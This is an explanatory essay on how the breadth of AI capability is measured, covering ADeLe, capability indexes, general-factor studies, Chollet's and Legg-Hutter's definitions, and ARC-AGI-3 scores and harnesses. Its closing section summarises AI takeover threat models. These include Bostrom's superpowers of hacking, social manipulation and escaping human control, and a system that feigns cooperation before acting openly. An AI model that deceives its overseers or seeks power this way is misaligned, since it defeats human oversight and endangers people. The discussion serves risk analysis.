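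Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced the ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. The scales rate how demanding each question is, rather than ranking a system against people. The 18 scales include attention, several kinds of reasoning and metacognition, and knowledge of different subjects. They run from 0 to 5 and above. A language model rates the questions using written descriptions of each level.

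The next step is to see how a system's success rate falls as the demand on one scale rises. Its ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If d is a question's demand and θ is the system's ability, a typical curve is:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

The number k determines how steeply the curve falls. With k = 2, a system with an ability of 3 has an 88% chance of success at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 12% at level 4. A question that only requires copying has low ratings, so answering it correctly barely raises the system's estimated ability.

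Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 15 language models and about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The ratings helped show what those benchmarks measured. For example, a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also required specialised knowledge and metacognition, so a model could fail it even if its reasoning was sound.

They then trained a program to predict from the ratings whether a model would get a particular question right. It was correct about 88% of the time for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure is hard to judge by itself, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, always predicting success would be correct 80% of the time. The better evidence is that predictions from the ratings were more accurate than those from two methods that used the text of the questions instead, especially for unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

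These results also give some evidence of construct validity. The ratings helped predict which questions the models missed, which suggests that the people who wrote the level descriptions were not badly wrong about what makes a question hard for a machine. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, and a method that works for individual questions may not work for a job that lasts weeks.

ADeLe also doesn't show how a system compares with an adult. A reasoning level of 4 shows what kinds of questions the system can handle, but researchers would have to test people to find out how many could handle the same questions.

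## What do indexes of many benchmarks show about breadth?

An index combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, whereas ADeLe breaks benchmarks down by the demands of their questions. Two well-known indexes are the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests and compares AI models. Both cover many kinds of task, but a high score may not mean that a model has broad abilities.

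### How the Epoch index links benchmarks

A benchmark is only informative for a while. Most models may score close to zero when it is new, and a few years later the best ones may all score close to 100%. Models from different periods have therefore often taken few of the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Their equation is:

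Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The curve has the same shape as ADeLe's, so a model's expected score is 50% when C equals D. But each model gets one ability estimate instead of 18, and the difficulties come from the models' scores instead of written descriptions. The slope is steep if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

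Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with a capability of 150, capability minus difficulty (C − D) is 4.6 on both benchmarks.

- On ARC-AGI, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 4.6, or 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%.
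- On WeirdML, it is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, which gives 59%.

The equation can also be used to estimate capabilities from scores. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Models P and Q take the easier test and score 50% and 88%. A score of 50% means that C equals D, and a score of 88% means that α(C − D) is 2, so Q's capability is 20 points above P's. Models Q and R take the harder test and score 12% and 50%, so by the same calculation R is 20 points above Q. R is therefore 40 points above P, even though P and R never took the same test.

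Nobody knows the slopes or difficulties in advance, so a program estimates them together with the models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A 2026 version of the index used 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The current method produces a best estimate of each model's capability and a range of plausible values.

The index's scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It compares the index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks. But IQ scores rank people against other people, and the index has no human reference group, so a score of 130 only places a model relative to other models.

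Adding one would be difficult. Most people do well on ARC-AGI's puzzles but little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern. The equation can't reproduce this because a test-taker with a higher C than another always has a higher expected score on every benchmark, whatever the difficulties and slopes are.

The index assumes that models don't differ in their relative strengths, so any such differences show up only as gaps between expected and actual scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false and say they chose it for simplicity. They found that Claude models did better than expected on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Still, the index's equation predicted most scores fairly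 well, so a single number was a reasonable summary of those models' results on those benchmarks.

### An average of chosen tests

Artificial Analysis uses a simpler method. It chooses a set of tests, gives each a weight and takes the average. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components for version 5.0.1, which was current in November 2026:

| Category | Component | What the model does | Weight |
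|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out tasks across simulated business software | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of existing software projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks by typing commands to a computer | 10% |
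| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does the same for scientific tasks | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recalls facts (10%) and avoids inventing them (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers very hard academic questions | 10% |

The index weights its four categories equally, but not the skills they test. FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests make up 40% of the index, and all three involve writing code or operating a computer through typed commands. A model that improved only at this kind of work could score higher in both the coding and science categories.

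Some components also need converting before they can be averaged. AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from comparing two pieces of work at a time, as chess ratings come from games between two players. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,000 counts as 25%, and a gain of 100 rating points adds 0.75 points to the overall index. Dividing by 1,000 would have made the same gain add 1.5 points.

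If Artificial Analysis replaced an easy test with a hard one, every model's average would fall, even though no model had become less able. Changes in grading can also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the models that grade answers, and scores rose slightly, and Claude Opus 5 led with 63. The Epoch index handles new tests better because it estimates their difficulty, so a low score on a very hard benchmark doesn't count heavily against a model.

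An index that estimates difficulty still depends on which tests it includes. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence on the Epoch index. Artificial Analysis sets its weights openly, while the Epoch index's weights depend partly on how many benchmarks of each kind people have made.

### Opposite strengths, same score

Suppose three systems have these scores in Artificial Analysis' four categories:

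| System | Knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| Z | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

X and Y have opposite strengths and Z has none, but all three score 40. The index therefore can't show which of them meets a given standard of breadth.

Epoch's equation gives the same result. For example, a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark might have the same slope and the same difficulty, 145. A system that scores 88% on coding and 12% on mathematics, one with the reverse scores, and one that scores 50% on both would all get a capability of 145, because that value best fits each pair of scores.

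Real models often have scores on only some of the benchmarks, which adds to the problem. Epoch AI requires at least four informative scores, but in principle all four could come from mathematics benchmarks. The model's "general" capability would then be estimated from mathematics alone, and its breadth would be assumed without being tested.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* partly remedies this by calculating separate capability scores for mathematics and software engineering. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index but uses only a model's scores in that domain. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The domain scores can show that a model is specialized, but not whether models are improving faster at mathematics than at programming, because Epoch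 AI scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Artificial Analysis also breaks down its results by profession. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each ability by how often it comes up in the work. In finance and accounting, for example, carrying out multi-step office tasks counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. A set of such scores gives more information about breadth than one general score does, though many of them could rise together if they share components.

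### Do the scores rise together?

A single score is easiest to justify if models that are good at one thing are usually good at the rest. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tested this with methods from human intelligence research. They analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

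They had expected four group factors below the general one, in line with CHC theory, but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge. They also gave reasons why the general factor might look stronger in models. The tests had many more questions than a person could sit through, which reduces random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a full human battery and did not cover spatial ability. The three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured almost the same thing.

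A general factor can be large even when the tests measure more than one ability. In principal component analysis, a related method, the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In the earlier example of a thousand adults, tests correlated at 0.7 if they measured the same ability and at 0.4 if they didn't. The first component accounts for 62.5% of the variation in that sample, close to Ilić and Gignac's 66%, although the scores depend on two abilities.

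Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation. The paper presents this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that another analysis from 2023 found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling). The blog attributes such disagreements partly to tests that aren't diverse enough.

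A general factor doesn't explain all the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component accounts for about half of it. Models that score high on the second component tend to be good at tasks that need many actions, such as operating a computer, and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The component was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known emphasis on coding agents.

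Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, and with so few, even random scores would often produce a first component that accounts for more than half of the variation. The best models were also close to full marks on some of these benchmarks by then, so the differences between their scores there were mostly noise. Krakauer calls the results provisional. When he added models one at a time to a single sample, the first component stayed above 90% throughout.

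### General ability or training scale?

A common factor shows that scores correlate, but not why. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 as one group, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because both increase with age. Something similar could happen with AI models. Newer models are usually better at everything, so a sample that covers several years will show strong correlations between almost any two tests.

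Krakauer checked this by removing the straight-line trend over time from the scores. On five benchmarks and 19 models, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Release date therefore explains some of the factor but not most of it, at least in this small sample.

Model size, meaning the number of parameters (mainly weights), could also produce a common factor. Suppose a mathematics test and a reading test each correlate with size at 0.8 and have nothing else in common. Their scores will then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and a factor analysis will find a common factor that is just size. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, with most of the gain coming below about 10 billion parameters.

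Kearns (2026) examined 19 reasoning and language tasks in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. The average correlation between the tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after controlling for the number of parameters. Much of the correlation remained, but training scale as a whole may explain more of it than parameter count does, since developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of text.

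Kearns also argues that the dominant factor in such studies is mostly a stand-in for size. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. In his own model, which includes size and an S-shaped link between ability and score, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. But a version with the S-shaped link and without size gave almost the same result (41% and 37%), so the S-shaped link, rather than the inclusion of size, seems to have split the dominant factor.

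*AGC-Bench* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation in 83 models' scores across six creative domains. After it removed whatever the scores shared with reasoning, one factor still accounted for 76.8%. This suggests that creativity scores don't just measure reasoning. Scale could still explain the factor, because a larger model could be better at creative tasks for reasons that a reasoning test doesn't measure.

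Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

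In the deep world, a high index score is a good reason to expect a model to do well on untested tasks, while in the contingent world it mainly shows that developers have covered the tasks in the index. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that was absent from their training, but outsiders rarely know what that training contained. Until someone does this convincingly, it is safer to treat the general factor as a summary of the benchmarks than as the machine equivalent of human general intelligence. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical, not cognitive.

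### What the indexes leave out

Comparing the Artificial Analysis index with the ten abilities in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues shows which abilities the index barely covers. The matches are approximate because most of the index's components require several abilities.

| Ability | Closest components of the index |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | AA-Omniscience, HLE-Diamond |
| Reading and writing | GDP.pdf, AA-Briefcase |
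| Mathematics | CritPt, parts of HLE-Diamond |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Parts of HLE-Diamond and the coding tests |
| Working memory | GDP.pdf, indirectly |
| Long-term memory storage | None |
| Long-term memory retrieval | AA-Omniscience |
| Visual processing | Images in GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond, for models that accept them |
| Auditory processing | None |
| Speed | None |

Artificial Analysis describes the index as primarily text-based and in English, and tests visual reasoning, speech and other languages separately. None of the index's nine components is devoted to attention or social cognition, two of the faculties in Burnell and colleagues' framework. The index also doesn't include tests of learning in unfamiliar environments, such as ARC-AGI-3.

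The index doesn't test long-term memory storage, even though AA-Briefcase simulates business projects that last several weeks. The model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, and may get standard versions of the earlier documents instead. This is a sensible way to keep the tasks comparable, but it means that a system could score 100 on the index without being able to remember anything from one day to the next.

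Factor analysis wouldn't reveal the gap either, because it can miss an ability that every model lacks, just as CHC theory can miss one that nearly all adults have.

The Epoch index is more varied. It has included tests of video, computer use and games, and Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. But Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning. The index also contains almost no tests of cyberattack or defence skills, so Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks for its separate cyber index.

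### Whole pieces of work

Another way to look for unevenness is to test models on work that people are paid to do. In 2025 OpenAI released *GDPval*, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compared the models' work with another professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good or better in just under half of the tasks.

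The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measured whether AI systems could complete 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and audio production, well enough for a client to accept the work. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of them.

The two results are compatible. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and mostly ended in a document, while many of the freelance projects took people days and required checking images, sound or three-dimensional models. Both tests cover a wide range of work, but a system could look close to professional level on one and nearly useless on the other. The tests also used different standards, so some of the gap reflects how strict the judges were rather than how uneven the systems were.

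Artificial Analysis now runs its own version of GDPval with 220 tasks, outside its main index. This version compares the work of different models and sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 on the rating scale. The ratings show which models are better, but no longer show how any of them compares with a professional.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted these horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, but the horizons they used came mainly from software tasks.

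METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to nine other benchmarks. Leading models had horizons of roughly one to several hours in software, mathematics and science questions, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. A model that could handle two hours of programming could therefore handle only about one to three minutes of clicking through ordinary software. The exact ratios are uncertain because METR had to estimate how long people take on many of the tasks, and models have improved a lot since. But errors in those estimates are unlikely to explain a gap that large, and a single capability score would not show it.

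## Is learning new tasks a better sign of generality?

A developer can raise a model's score on an index by training it on material like the tests. Some researchers therefore prefer to measure how well a system learns tasks that nobody prepared it for. Burnell and colleagues count learning as one of ten faculties, but those who prefer this measure consider it most of what generality means. In their view, the learning method behind AlphaGo is more general than the finished program.

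### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, gave this idea its most ambitious form. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out from experience what earns a reward. Their formula is:

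Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

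Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. The table shows the rewards of three agents and their totals.

| Agent | 2 bits (weight 1/4) | 3 bits (weight 1/8) | 5 bits (weight 1/32) | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |

B succeeds in only one environment but scores higher than A, which does fairly well in all three. The formula rewards breadth, but ability in the simplest environments can outweigh it.

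Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects this justification. It is a weak justification for a measure of breadth, because a rule for choosing between hypotheses doesn't show that success in simple environments matters more.

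Nobody can calculate the formula exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify all of them. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but never determine it exactly. They acknowledge that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Program length also depends on the programming language, so a different language would give different weights.

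The formula has no human reference group either. Most of the environments it covers are unlike any situation people face, and Legg and Hutter intended this because they thought human intelligence "far too limited" to define intelligence in general. But a score of 0.2 wouldn't show whether an agent was broader than a person unless someone could also calculate a score for people.

### Skill relative to preparation

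Universal intelligence counts an agent's rewards however the agent came to earn them. A program whose designers had built in the solution to a maze would score as well there as one that explored the maze and worked it out. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, tried to correct for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given three things:

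- its priors, or the knowledge it starts with
- its experience, or the practice and data it gets
- the generalisation difficulty, or how far the task differs from what the system already knows

Without some of Chollet's weights, the contribution of one task is roughly:

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems become equally good at the same game and both start with 20 units of relevant knowledge. The first needs 20 units of experience and the second needs 180. Knowledge and experience add up to 40 units for the first system and 200 for the second, so the first is five times as efficient. A third system that started with 180 units of knowledge and needed only 20 units of experience would also total 200, so it would be no more efficient than the second. Under this definition, programmers therefore can't raise a system's intelligence by writing their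 own knowledge into it.

Chollet's full definition also relies on the lengths of programs, so it is hard to calculate exactly for the same reason as Legg and Hutter's. But he thinks a measure should apply to a stated range of tasks, and that tests of general AI should compare systems with people who start from similar basic knowledge, which makes a practical test possible.

One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, reasonably doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence. A hospital that wants help with diagnosis needs a system that diagnoses well, however much data its training took. Learning efficiency matters more if the hospital expects new diseases.

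### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours and a set of possible actions, but no instructions. The player has to discover through trial and error what the squares represent, what the actions do and how to win. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles.

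The benchmark has 135 games. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that plays them, 25 are public, 55 are semi-private games for ARC Prize's own evaluations, and 55 are private games for competitions. The games require only basic concepts, so specialised knowledge shouldn't help much.

Finishing a level isn't enough for a high score. If h is the human baseline for the number of actions and a is the number the model took, its score for the level is:

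(h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

For example, if the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%, as *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. Because the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions is squared, a model that tries every possible action until something works scores poorly. Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game.

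The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation isn't counted, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. In Chollet's terms, the score measures how much experience of the game a model needs, but not its preparation. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would get the same score for the same play as one that had never seen anything like them.

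The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. It comes from tests with about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. An average person would not necessarily score 100%, even though ARC Prize says that people can solve every environment. Suppose three people finish a level in 5, 10 and 20 actions. The baseline is 10, so they score 115%, 100% and 25%, an average of 80%. People who give up score zero for the level, which lowers the average further. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%.

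### From under 1% to 100%

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% at the launch in March. The baseline then was the second-best of ten players, which is harder to match than a median. After ARC Prize rescored the launch models in April, the best result was still only 0.50%. The table shows how scores changed over the rest of the year. The standard harness gives all models the same simple interface, while the provider adapter uses the developer's own methods for managing long conversations.

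| When reported | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the July test of that model used only one reasoning setting because time was short. The December figures come from Faisal, who was reporting results ARC Prize had published two days earlier.

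GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even once AI could finish the games.

### How much of the gain came from the harness?

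OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol explains why the harness matters so much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later results for GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion.

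The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the most surprising of those results. With its reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. A model set to "none" should produce little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so much of the gain may have come from how the adapter handled the record of the game.

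The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people in one respect, because the human testers could remember their own plans between moves. But the standard harness allows a more direct comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. Chollet, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepts general-purpose settings available to all of a provider's customers. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

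Such harnesses can produce very high scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes a program that simulates the game, checks it against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games. ARC Prize hasn't verified this figure. The method was also generous, because if the first model scored below 80 on a game, the second model tried it too, and the better score counted.

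Results on public games are weak evidence of learning, because harness designers can study the games first. In an earlier test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is better evidence, because it was achieved on the semi-private games with a harness that wasn't specific to them.

But the harness can't explain the whole rise. The best score with the standard harness went from 0.50% to 81.2% in about nine months, so the models themselves must have become much better at these games.

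### Broad learning or a knack for puzzles?

Claude Opus 5 is the first Anthropic model developed after ARC-AGI-3 and its format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it trained on the test games themselves. ARC Prize attributes the model's gain on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning.

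Witness, a private set of puzzle games, offers a partial check. Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Claude Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, says this pattern fits training on a particular genre of puzzle, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

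Faisal reports that the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56%, and that all the winning systems can run offline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built. The contest uses different games, so its scores can't be compared directly with those in the table. Still, if a purpose-built system can score over 70% on games it hasn't seen, a high score doesn't require much breadth outside this kind of game.

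Low scores are ambiguous too, because people see the grid as a picture but a model may get it as a long list of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* claims that performance on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. The Decoder disagrees about perception, because Claude Opus 4.6 could play the familiar game almost perfectly. But that model had a handmade harness, which might have helped it interpret the grid. Some of the improvement since March could therefore come from reading grids better rather than learning rules better.

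ARC Prize says that GPT-6 Astra represents "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is AGI. It adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

That conclusion seems right. GPT-6 Astra can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from less experience than most people need, which no model could do at the start of the year. This doesn't show whether it can learn other things as quickly or retain them. A stronger test of broad learning would use several very different kinds of task, in formats that didn't exist when the developer trained the model.

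### If people are specialists too

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, also want to measure how fast systems learn, but they reject human breadth as the target. They think it is circular to define generality by what people can do and then conclude that people have it. As evidence that evolution made people specialists, they cite Moravec's paradox, which is that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse.

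They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the goal instead. Such a system could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't. They expect specialised systems to get there first, because a system that devotes all its resources to one task should do better at it than one that divides them. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins. They don't think the same system should also do household chores such as laundry.

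Goldfeder and colleagues support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. Real tasks have a lot in common, and a method that exploits what they share can do well on many of them. Goldfeder and colleagues also accept that a broad system might match a specialist if it had specialised parts. Tested as a whole, such a system would still count as broad.

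Hassabis's reply that being general is different from being universal points to the best defence of human comparisons, which is that they don't depend on people being able to learn everything. Someone who wants to know whether AI could take over the work of a company or a government has to compare it with the people who do that work now, however specialised those people are.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal also requires great breadth. A system that could learn to beat people at any human task would have to cover everything people do, which is more than many definitions of AGI require. They therefore object more to the word "general" and to treating human performance as a ceiling than to the value of breadth. They also don't say how to decide which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count, so anyone testing for superhuman adaptable intelligence would first have to draw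 up a list of tasks.

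## Which abilities would a system need to threaten people?

Some writers have listed the abilities a system would need to take power from people or kill them. Unlike the tasks in the measures described so far, these abilities were chosen for how much harm a system could do with them. The lists differ a lot, partly because they concern different kinds of harm.

### People using a system, and a system acting alone

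*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (*Science*, 2024) treats malicious use and the loss of human control as separate risks. In malicious use, a person does harm with a system's help. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

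Suppose sabotaging a power grid takes five things: a motive, a plan, knowledge of the grid's software, the skill to break into it, and a way to avoid detection. A saboteur who lacks only the skill to break in needs a system with just that skill, while a system acting on its own needs all five or has to get the missing ones from someone else.

More generally, malicious use is possible if a person and a system together have everything that the harm requires. A system acting alone must have all of it, so breadth matters much more in that case. In malicious use, the system only has to supply what the person lacks, so a chatbot that can provide a lot of information about software is no help to a saboteur who already knows all of it.

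Somani and colleagues include the words "general-purpose" in their definition of loss of control, so a narrow system can't cause it under that definition. That may suit a report on emergency planning, but it isn't evidence that narrow systems are safe. Even with hardly any cognitive breadth, the missile defence system that Bundy worried about could have started a war against its makers' wishes.

However, that machine would not have resisted being switched off. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar point about nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but, unlike a power-seeking system, doesn't work against the people cleaning it up. He thinks systems that don't seek power can do only as much harm as their existing power allows, and that people would probably notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's survival. This is too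 optimistic about a machine that already controls nuclear weapons. But most systems start with far less power, which is why lists of the abilities needed for loss of control mainly cover ways a system could gain more.

### What taking power would require

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed six "superpowers" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, gives their uses for a system that wants to take over the world:

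- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opponents
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, to create weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money for the takeover

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. A system that hacks better than any individual would not qualify if the world's security engineers, working together, could match it. This standard is far higher than the percentiles in "Levels of AGI" or in Burnell and colleagues' profiles, which compare a system with individual people.

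In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. It gradually takes over that work and may acquire any superpowers it lacked. It then makes a long-term plan while pretending to be cooperative, and later acts in the open. The system doesn't need broad abilities at the start, because it can acquire them along the way.

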